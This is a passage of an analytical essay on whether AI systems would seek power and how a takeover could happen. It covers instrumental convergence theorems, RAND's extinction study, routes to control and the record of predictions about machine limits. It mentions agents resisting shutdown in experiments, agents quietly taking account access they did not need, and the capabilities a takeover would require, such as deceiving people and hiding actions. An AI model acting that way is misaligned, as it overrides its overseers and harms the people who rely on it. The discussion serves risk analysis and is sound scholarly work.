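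Tarsney proved a result for each of four definitions of "wider". In the table, the agent chooses between positions X and Y.

| X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More likely to choose X than Y |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and all small variations on them | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X would meet the first condition if we relabelled the outcomes in Y | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
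| X would meet the second condition if we relabelled the outcomes in Y | More likely to choose X than Y |

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get whatever it would have got by being off, or it can do something else. The choice between A and the other three outcomes fits the third row, because relabelling A as B makes it one of the options on the right. The general theorem guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to go right as left, but in that example we can count the orders and find that it goes right in three out of four.

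Gallow complained that, on some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary but thinks they still have implications for behaviour. An agent will run at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that gives it more power in the sense of the second row.

Tarsney also proved that these results don't extend to every choice. No complete ranking of positions by power can correctly predict, for every distribution of goals, which of any two positions a random agent is more likely to prefer. In one example with three possible outcomes, an agent in position X can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In position Y, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes and hates the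 third gets an expected utility of 1 from X and 4/5 from Y. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/2 from X and 3/5 from Y. Neither position gives more power for every kind of goal, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from all-powerful and seeking power is risky. It would predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A good chance of such power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or the costs were very high. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones, and allows that their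 values may predictably make them uninterested in power.

The theorems explain why an AI would seek power. How often a real AI would act on that reason depends on its training and what it could gain.

### Goals with an end date

Boudry thinks that instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity about goals. *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are non-negotiable drives that persist in every context, from the narrow, context-dependent targets programmed into machines. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry notes that a chess engine doesn't resist being switched off just before it delivers mate, although it can't checkmate anyone while unplugged. Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. Designers could even add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to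 zero.

The chess engine is weaker evidence than it seems. It represents the board and pieces but not its own power supply, so it couldn't resist being unplugged, whatever its goals. Some language-model agents do have information about their own shutdown and have resisted it in experiments, although Boudry attributes this to role-play. Quanta Magazine points out that in one of these experiments, a person had told the model that nothing mattered except its goal.

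Boudry's recommendation is sensible, and an agent that really had such conditional goals would have little reason to fight for its survival. But a trained system doesn't always adopt its reward as its goal, so writing the rule into the reward might not be enough. Customers also have uses for agents that work on long tasks. LeCun's robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, but an agent that manages a pension fund for thirty years would have a reason to survive for decades.

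### Whether AI systems are under selection

Some critics dispute the claim that AI did not evolve. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in rates of reproduction, and can act on software. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies is already producing such selection. In Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks writes that a business that steals trade secrets or deceives regulators will tend to beat more principled rivals if the rewards are high and detection is difficult. The same pressure may lead developers to create AI systems that behave selfishly, which in Hendrycks's sense requires neither malice nor sentience. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour self-preserving behaviour.

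Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like the blind process that produced selfish animals, as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. They also argue that it isn't clear selfish systems would win even in a ruthless market, because customers want obedient ones.

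That is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfishness. But breeders select for the traits they notice. A company that buys an AI agent can easily see whether it finished the job, but may not see that it gave itself access to accounts it didn't need. Customers who keep choosing the agents that finish the most jobs could unintentionally favour such habits. Whether this happens depends on how closely people inspect the agents, and neither side can settle that from general facts about evolution.

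Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps changes that improve a model's score, but it doesn't reward survival as such. A model that scores badly has its parameters adjusted instead of dying without offspring. Training would produce a survival drive only if the drive, or something that came with it, improved the score.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, where people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says he thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than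 they suggest. So LeCun and Zador's premise about evolution may describe today's systems reasonably well, but it could become false if people lose control of which systems get copied.

### Who had heard of the reason

A person's failure to think of a reason why an AI would want power is good evidence that there is none only if they would probably have thought of an existing reason. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence". Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

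If only the experts who knew the term could have thought of the reason, a given expert would have had only about a 20% chance of thinking of it, so failing to do so would be weak evidence that the reason doesn't exist. The true chance is probably higher, because people can have an idea without knowing its name. For example, someone who has never heard the term can still see that a robot can't fetch coffee after it has been switched off. The link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern is also hard to interpret, because people might worry more if they knew the argument, or those who aren't worried might not read about it.

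LeCun knows the argument well and rejects it because he trusts designers to include safeguards. A reader who has never encountered the argument but is convinced by his article has much weaker grounds for rejecting it than he does.

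## Failing to see how a takeover could happen

Many people who accept that an AI might have a reason to seek power can't see how it would get any, since it has no hands and people own the buildings it runs in. They are probably right about the systems of 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It is harder to say whether a system that had improved in all these ways could find a way to take over.

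### RAND's search for a scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out, and they tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

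The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Nuclear war fitted their hypothesis best. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors, because the explosions couldn't reach everyone and would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was harder to dismiss. An illness that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, but the team couldn't rule out a deadlier illness.

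The RAND researchers found heating the planet the hardest threat to rule out. People could move towards the poles to escape ordinary climate change, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report added that it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

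RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

They thought an AI that lacked any of these four capabilities would fail. In Vermeer's summary, extinction would be very hard to cause but can't be ruled out, and someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

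This is less reassuring than a sceptic might have hoped, because three people who expected to find nothing found one possible counterexample and one case they couldn't settle. The word "conclusively" also made their hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario that only might work doesn't contradict it.

### Control without extinction

A takeover doesn't have to kill everyone. This was the main objection to RAND's study of AI and extinction in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population of a country they want. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argued that an AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means it liked and without hurrying.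 A commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is fair, but a study with that limit can't settle whether takeover is possible.

The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it is. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the death toll doesn't include what it took to build that army. An AI would first need to get something like it.

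Still, two of RAND's four requirements no longer apply if the AI's aim is control. The AI would not need to aim to kill everyone, since it might want power only as a means to something else. It also wouldn't have to survive without human maintainers, because the people it controlled could keep running the power stations. It would still need to influence important physical systems and persuade or deceive a lot of people. Those are serious obstacles, but RAND's calculations about survivors aren't relevant to them.

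### What would have to go wrong

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) asked which barriers would have to fail for that to happen, rather than looking for a scenario that works. In one pathway, developers build a system whose aims differ from theirs, tests miss the problem, restrictions on the system's access fail, regulators don't prevent its use, and nobody intervenes in time. Even then, society might recover. Any barrier that works can interrupt the sequence, and evidence that one could fail is not evidence that they all would.

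Sienicki and Sienicki also included an outcome that RAND left out, in which people survive and may even prosper but permanently lose real influence over the future. This could happen without a disaster if institutions hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody has the knowledge or staff to take them back. A bank could keep the legal right to switch off its AI system long after becoming unable to operate without it. RAND's researchers thought extinction was implausible unless someone intended it, while Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a catastrophe requires no intention to do harm. Both can be right, because gradual loss of control is much easier to cause by accident than extinction.

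Their accounting shows what a search can miss. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be any of the permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of control. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all of these if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 5% probability, that humanity would avoid a permanent outcome in 90% of such cases, and that there is a 1% chance of losing control without any catastrophe. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01, or 1.5%. Two-thirds of this comes from cases with no catastrophe, which someone looking only for disasters would miss.

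Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own and deliberately leave out practical detail, so a sceptic who couldn't see a workable route to takeover before reading them won't see one afterwards. They outline a possible route but don't show that any AI could complete it.

### When an empty search is evidence

RAND's work on nuclear weapons comes close to the standard of Hale's detective, who would have found traces if there had been any. The limits it relied on, such as the number of warheads and the spread of the population, apply to every plan that uses the existing weapons, however clever the planner, so the researchers didn't have to imagine each plan separately.

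They had no such limit for the whole range of things an AI might try. They examined three threats that people already feared, and they acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods, which could kill everyone even if each method alone would leave survivors. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a workable route if there is one, and never mistakes an unworkable route for a workable one. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a route exists should still think it 41% likely after the search finds nothing.

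The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford has found a similar weakness in scientific reasoning. Scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals. According to Konstantinou's *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022), Stanford thinks we can trust this method only if we are reasonably sure that we have considered all the likely alternatives. He argues that scientists working on fundamental theories have repeatedly failed to do so. The University of Turku's *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021) quotes his example of mechanics, which passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the available evidence supported the later theories, which nobody had thought of yet, just as well as the one scientists accepted.

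The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that this record may be a poor guide to the present, since modern theories are more precise and have survived harder tests, which makes unknown rivals less likely. Stanford answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that professional science has become more conservative, so scientists today may be worse than their predecessors at thinking of radical alternatives. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the answer varies by case, depending on factors such as how the scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around.

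Under Dellsén's test, if thousands of researchers with different training had looked for a route to takeover for a century and found none, that would be strong evidence that there wasn't one. RAND's search is weaker evidence, because its team had only three people and they were reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

But Stanford's argument doesn't transfer easily to an AI takeover. He accepts that eliminating alternatives works in many ordinary cases, and a struggle for power may be more like those than like fundamental physics. It would involve money, persuasion, computers and weapons, which people already know a great deal about. There may also be defences that nobody has thought of. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses a podcast interview in which LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures. He expects people to have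 AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If we should allow for unknown attacks, we should also allow for unknown defences, and Stanford's history of science doesn't show which would have the larger effect.

### The chess analogy

When asked how a takeover could happen, people who worry about one often answer with an analogy to chess. A club player facing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could reliably predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as it does.

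The usual rating system for chess players makes such forecasts without considering moves at all. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. So we can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent even if we can't see how. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* adds that the program misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand but still beats every human player. An AI might likewise have obvious weaknesses and still outmanoeuvre us.

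The analogy with chess is limited because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. Stockfish has the full position and all the legal moves, so it can test its plans by calculation before making a move. An AI seeking power would not know who was watching it or how people would react. It would often have to find out by trying, which takes time and could give it away. Chess ratings also come from an enormous number of games between real opponents, while there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

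Greater skill also doesn't help in every game. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent. The chess analogy works only if a stronger player has some way to win in the real world, which is what the sceptic doubts. Chess can't establish this, though it is plausible, since people have often gained power over others by outwitting them.

People would also start with far more resources than an AI, including the data centres, the power stations and the armies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal recalls childhood games against a much stronger father. When the father played without his queen, the child had a real chance of winning, although the father still won many of the games. A material advantage can make up for a large difference in skill, but nobody knows how large a difference people's advantages over an AI would make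 up for. An AI might also be able to persuade some people to change sides, whereas a chess player can't win over the opponent's pieces.

### Five steps and ten routes

A story about takeover usually has several steps. Suppose an AI has to avoid detection, acquire money, get into important computer systems, recruit human helpers and defeat the response. If each step has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the probability of the whole story is

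0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Although each step is likely, the whole story will probably not come true. This is easy to miss because each added detail makes a story more vivid, even though it can only make the story less probable.

The calculation works only if 0.8 is the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If someone judged each step separately and gave it 0.8, the probability of all five could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It might well be above 0.33, since an AI that had managed the first four steps would probably be good at the fifth. A real planner could also try something else when a step failed, which a story with a single plot leaves out.

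Now consider a sceptic who hears ten different stories and gives each a probability of 0.02. It is reasonable to disbelieve every one of them. But if the ten routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

That is nearly one in five, so doubting each story separately doesn't dispose of them all.

The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. Most routes need the same things, including an AI that is capable enough, has a motive and goes unnoticed for long enough. If any of these is missing, many routes fail together. The table shows how much this matters when each route has a 2% chance of success.

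| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| No two could both succeed | 20% |
| They are independent | 18% |
| All need one condition with a 4% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance | 4% |
| They all succeed or all fail | 2% |

The number of routes also depends partly on how they are described. Anyone can turn one story into ten by varying the details, but the 2% must then be divided among the versions, not given to each. So 18% is not an estimate of the danger. A sceptic who thinks all the routes depend on one unlikely condition can reasonably stay close to 2%, but then needs to say what the condition is and why it is unlikely.

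Safeguards can also depend on one another, which can make them more likely to all fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or information. If five independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that something disables all five at once, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, a thousand times higher.

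## The record of claims about what machines cannot do

Nobody has measured how often people would conceive of something a machine could do, but their past claims about what machines could never do give some indication. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made an early list of sixteen things that people said no machine would ever do, and remarked that they usually gave no support for these claims.

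### Turing's list

The table sorts his list by how it looks in late 2026.

| On Turing's list | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learn from experience, make mistakes, use words properly, make someone fall in love with it, do something really new | Machines have done all of these |
| Be resourceful, friendly or kind, show initiative, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, behave in as many different ways as a person | Language models often behave like this, though critics call some of it imitation |
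| Fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, think about itself | No agreed test |
| Be beautiful | A matter of taste, in 1950 as now |

Samuel's checkers program learned from experience before 1960, and people have fallen in love with chatbots. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026 was new [citation needed].

Turing thought people had reached these conclusions by generalising from the machines they knew. A man sees thousands of machines in his life, all of them ugly and each useful for only one narrow job, and he concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limits to the machines' small storage capacity, which was already growing.

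This is close to Mill's explanation of why people couldn't conceive of motion without contact. Turing had little evidence for his explanation, apart from the disbelief people had shown a few years earlier when they heard what computers could do but not how they worked. His explanation also doesn't account for the whole list. Turing suspected that many of the objections were really about consciousness. Someone with that objection won't be impressed by a machine that does what they said it couldn't, because any mechanical method will seem to them "rather base".

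### Dreyfus on rules and chess

Dreyfus first attacked AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compared that paper with what had happened since.

His criticism of rule-based AI has held up very well. He argued that the programs of the time could not handle ambiguous language or context, and that the field repeated a cycle of early success, grand promises and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues found these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and thought he was often right for the right reasons. Rule-based AI declined from the 1980s, and the language models of 2026 don't depend on it.

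But Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers, and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines. That was wrong. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay.

Dreyfus's record on chess is mixed too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus replied that even decent chess programs were a long way off. He was right about Simon's deadline, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until May 1997. But a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967. Readers still disagree about whether he meant that cleverer search and faster machines could never produce a champion.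 He later said he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this no weight, because they think the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singled out a claim from September 1967 that nobody could reasonably expect an arm controlled by a digital computer to move fast enough for ping-pong. This is Papert's own, unsympathetic summary of the claim. By 2024, a robot arm from Google DeepMind had won nearly half its matches against human players.

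### Hofstadter's change of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone, and he labelled the prediction as speculation. He thought programs might one day beat everyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

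Davis thought Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this. He was slightly early, since Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue in their first match, but Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. The program was still very far from general intelligence. Davis noted that it couldn't determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Hofstadter could imagine a machine that beat everyone at chess, but he wrongly thought it would also need the rest of a human mind. People who say that an AI could seek power only if it had feelings may be making a similar mistake, though the example of one chess program isn't enough to show that they are.

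In June 2023 Douglas Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had never seen a reason in principle why computers couldn't rival human intelligence, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Then Deep Blue arrived, followed by programs that beat the best Go players, good machine translation, and language models that could answer difficult questions. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He was also surprised that anything deep could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and said this showed he was naive. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

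Hofstadter has greatly shortened his timescale. Around 1993 he wrote an essay about who "we" would be in 2493. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he had later changed the year to 2093 and was wondering whether to change it again to 2033.

These surprises are weaker evidence about Hofstadter's hit rate than four independent misses would be. If he had been right 90% of the time, and the questions about chess, Go, translation and conversation had been independent, the chance of missing all four would have been 1 in 10,000. But he had learned to program on machines where a single typing error could make a program fail, and he judged later machines by the same belief that computers are rigid. If that belief decided all four answers, the chance was closer to 1 in 10. He also chose the examples himself, and naturally chose ones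 that had surprised him.

His new fears have not yet been tested against events. He told Kim that when people ask how soon AI will eclipse humanity, part of him says five years, part says twenty, and part has no idea.

### Landgrebe and Smith on conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that it is impossible "for mathematical reasons" to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. In their view, no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, partly because what people say next can depend on much more than what was said just before. They also thought that conversation varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough examples to train a machine. Finally, they argued that a machine couldn't learn to interpret conversations from the words alone, because people leave much of what they mean unsaid.

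They extended the argument in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes the book's claim that nobody can find a solution, "for a priori reasons of mathematics". In September 2022, Landgrebe told Dormehl (2022), in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that when customers had asked why he didn't build chatbots, he had answered, "because they won't work". This may have been good business advice when he gave it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the interview.

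The 2019 paper's practical standard for general intelligence is that a machine should be able to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without people having to make a special effort because it is a machine. The best language models of late 2026 do this easily in writing. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people exchanged messages for five minutes with another person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

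Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that this isn't full generality, because a typed chat lacks the facial expressions and gestures they regard as part of dialogue. But the obstacles they described should have prevented the typed chat as well. Their book also treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence. So either language models have mastered language and general intelligence already exists by the book's standard, or machines can do a great deal without mastering language.

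Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that the book shows only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques. The 2019 paper had already included the words "given our current mathematics", which make the claim much weaker than "never".

The University at Buffalo's press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), conceded that sceptics had been wrong about space flight and nanotechnology, but presented the book's argument as different because it was mathematical. Mathematics can set permanent limits. In the 1930s Turing proved that any digital computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some of them wrongly or not at all. No machine can escape this result, because one that did would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith had found no such contradiction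 in a machine that converses. They had argued that no known model would work, but training on large amounts of text, a method they had considered and dismissed, turned out to work well.

The press release also said that nobody could engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. This claim is harder to judge, because language models can do many things that no crow can but can't look after themselves in a wood as a crow does.

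### Forecasts that came too early

The optimists have a poor record too. Simon published his 1957 forecasts with Allen Newell the following year. Dreyfus (2012) was still citing their paper more than half a century later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, supposedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was "three to eight years" away. Gary Smith (2022) used that quotation to mock the field in *Chatbots*, though Minsky had disputed it. Turing had forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions.

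| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Not yet |
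| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Not yet |
| A machine will have average human intelligence (attributed to Minsky, 1970) | 1973–1978 | Missed; people disagree about whether it has happened since |
| Interrogators will often mistake a machine for a person (Turing, 1950) | About 2000 | GPT-4.5 met the standard in 2025 |

The chess, theorem and conversation forecasts came true 25 to 30 years late. Counting the theorem forecast as fulfilled is the most generous of these judgments, since people had posed the Robbins conjecture and the program only proved it.

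Dreyfus attributed such forecasts to the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes the fallacy as extrapolating wildly from an initial success. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on.

Optimists about AI have also reasoned from a failure to conceive something, concluding that nothing would stop them because they couldn't see what would. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of a set of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers could formalise part of their understanding of a concept and assumed they could formalise the rest. Computers were already doing difficult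 mathematics, so nobody had much reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be far harder.

Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't guarantee later success. But he also said there was no reason to think AI was even possible, which doesn't follow from people having been too optimistic about it. Later that year, a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start the wave of research that produced today's language models.

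### Five case studies

Armstrong and colleagues examined the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's paper, Searle's Chinese room, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and Omohundro's paper on the drives that AI systems would develop. They tried to judge each using only what people knew when it appeared, because hindsight makes past errors look obvious. Dreyfus did much better than the Dartmouth proposal, although by that standard the proposal should have been the most reliable of the five. Its organisers included some of the best computer scientists alive, while Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts.

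Searle's Chinese room argument put no limit on what a program could do, so a 2014 paper drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that researchers who attributed understanding to simple rule-based programs would fail, and they did. Another, which Searle never made himself, was that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to build a human-level AI than a team programming ordinary computers. It was too early to judge that prediction in 2014, but language models running on ordinary chips have since gone much further than anything built from brain-like components.

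Nine volunteers assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, divided into 172 statements. They rated 42% true or weakly true, a respectable score for fairly specific claims. In his own two assessments, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

Armstrong and colleagues' verdict on Omohundro is the one most relevant to takeover. They considered it nearly certain that AI systems could develop drives to protect themselves and gather resources. They thought the stronger claim, that such systems very probably would, needed further assumptions. Many people turn down power, for example, and Omohundro gave no real evidence that AI systems would differ from them. But they also noted that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, and that each proposal had turned out to be flawed. They took this as some evidence, but not proof, that the danger is real.

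All five predictors were overconfident. Armstrong and colleagues found that explicit models did better than expert intuition, and that forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were almost worthless. In a collection of 95 such forecasts, the experts' dates were as widely scattered as everyone else's, and more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. One difficulty is that nobody can predict when an insight will come, and they gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time.

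### What the record can't show

People are much more likely to remember a confident claim that machines will never do something if a machine later does it. Suppose sceptics made 100 claims about what machines couldn't do, and 20 were wrong. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember ten errors and four successes. The sceptics would seem to have been wrong 71% of the time instead of 20%. Optimists' mistakes are memorable for the same reason, so a list of either side's well-known claims doesn't give a reliable error rate. Dreyfus, Hofstadter, and Landgrebe and Smith are on the list of sceptics partly because their claims were bold and easy to find.

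The record is also biased against claims that machines will never do something. A commenter on Armstrong and colleagues' *AI prediction case study 2* pointed out that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. A machine can refute a "never" claim at any time, but nothing can confirm one. The reverse is true of predictions that machines will eventually do something. Verdicts on claims with deadlines can change too. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, but one of those tasks was to make machines use language, which they now do.

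Failed predictions that machines could never play chess well or hold a conversation don't show whether machines can feel. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Even if Turing was right, neither his reply nor the fact that machines can now write sonnets shows whether they feel anything.

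A claim that nobody can check may share a premise with one that can be tested. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine cannot have a will because there is no mathematical model of one. Barry Smith told Dormehl that without an evil will there is "nothing to be afraid of". But they used the same reasoning to argue that machines could not hold a conversation, and engineers built such machines anyway.

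## Whether imagined takeovers deserve the same discount

When Severin Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one replied that people rule it out as impossible. Another replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Sceptics have made similar complaints in public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, who doubted many of the speculative and sometimes futuristic predictions about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacked the evidence its title led readers to expect. (Critics had told the three that their own work would destroy the world.)

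These complaints raise a fair question. If failing to imagine a takeover is often weak evidence that none can happen, why should succeeding count for more? The two inferences look like mirror images:

- I can imagine an AI takeover, so it is possible.
- I cannot imagine an AI takeover, so it is impossible.

The two speakers often have different claims in mind. Almost anyone can imagine a world ruled by machines, because films start with one, and few sceptics would deny that such a world is conceivable. Sceptics doubt that events could lead to it from a world like ours, and someone who has only pictured the machines in charge hasn't imagined how they got there. To compare the inferences fairly, both people have to consider the same claim. This section uses the harder one, that an AI could get from its data centre to control over humanity.

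### What a success is worth

The hit rate d, for possible things, and the false-alarm rate f, for impossible ones, determine the weight of a success as well as a failure. By Bayes' theorem, a success gives

new odds = old odds × d/f.

If d is greater than f, a success raises the odds that the thing is possible. 1 − d is then smaller than 1 − f, so a failure lowers those odds. As long as failing just means not succeeding, success is evidence for possibility exactly when failure is evidence against it. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a person's success in imagining a takeover as evidence if you would have treated the same person's failure as worthless.

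The two can still differ a lot in strength.

| Hit rate d | False-alarm rate f | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.89 |

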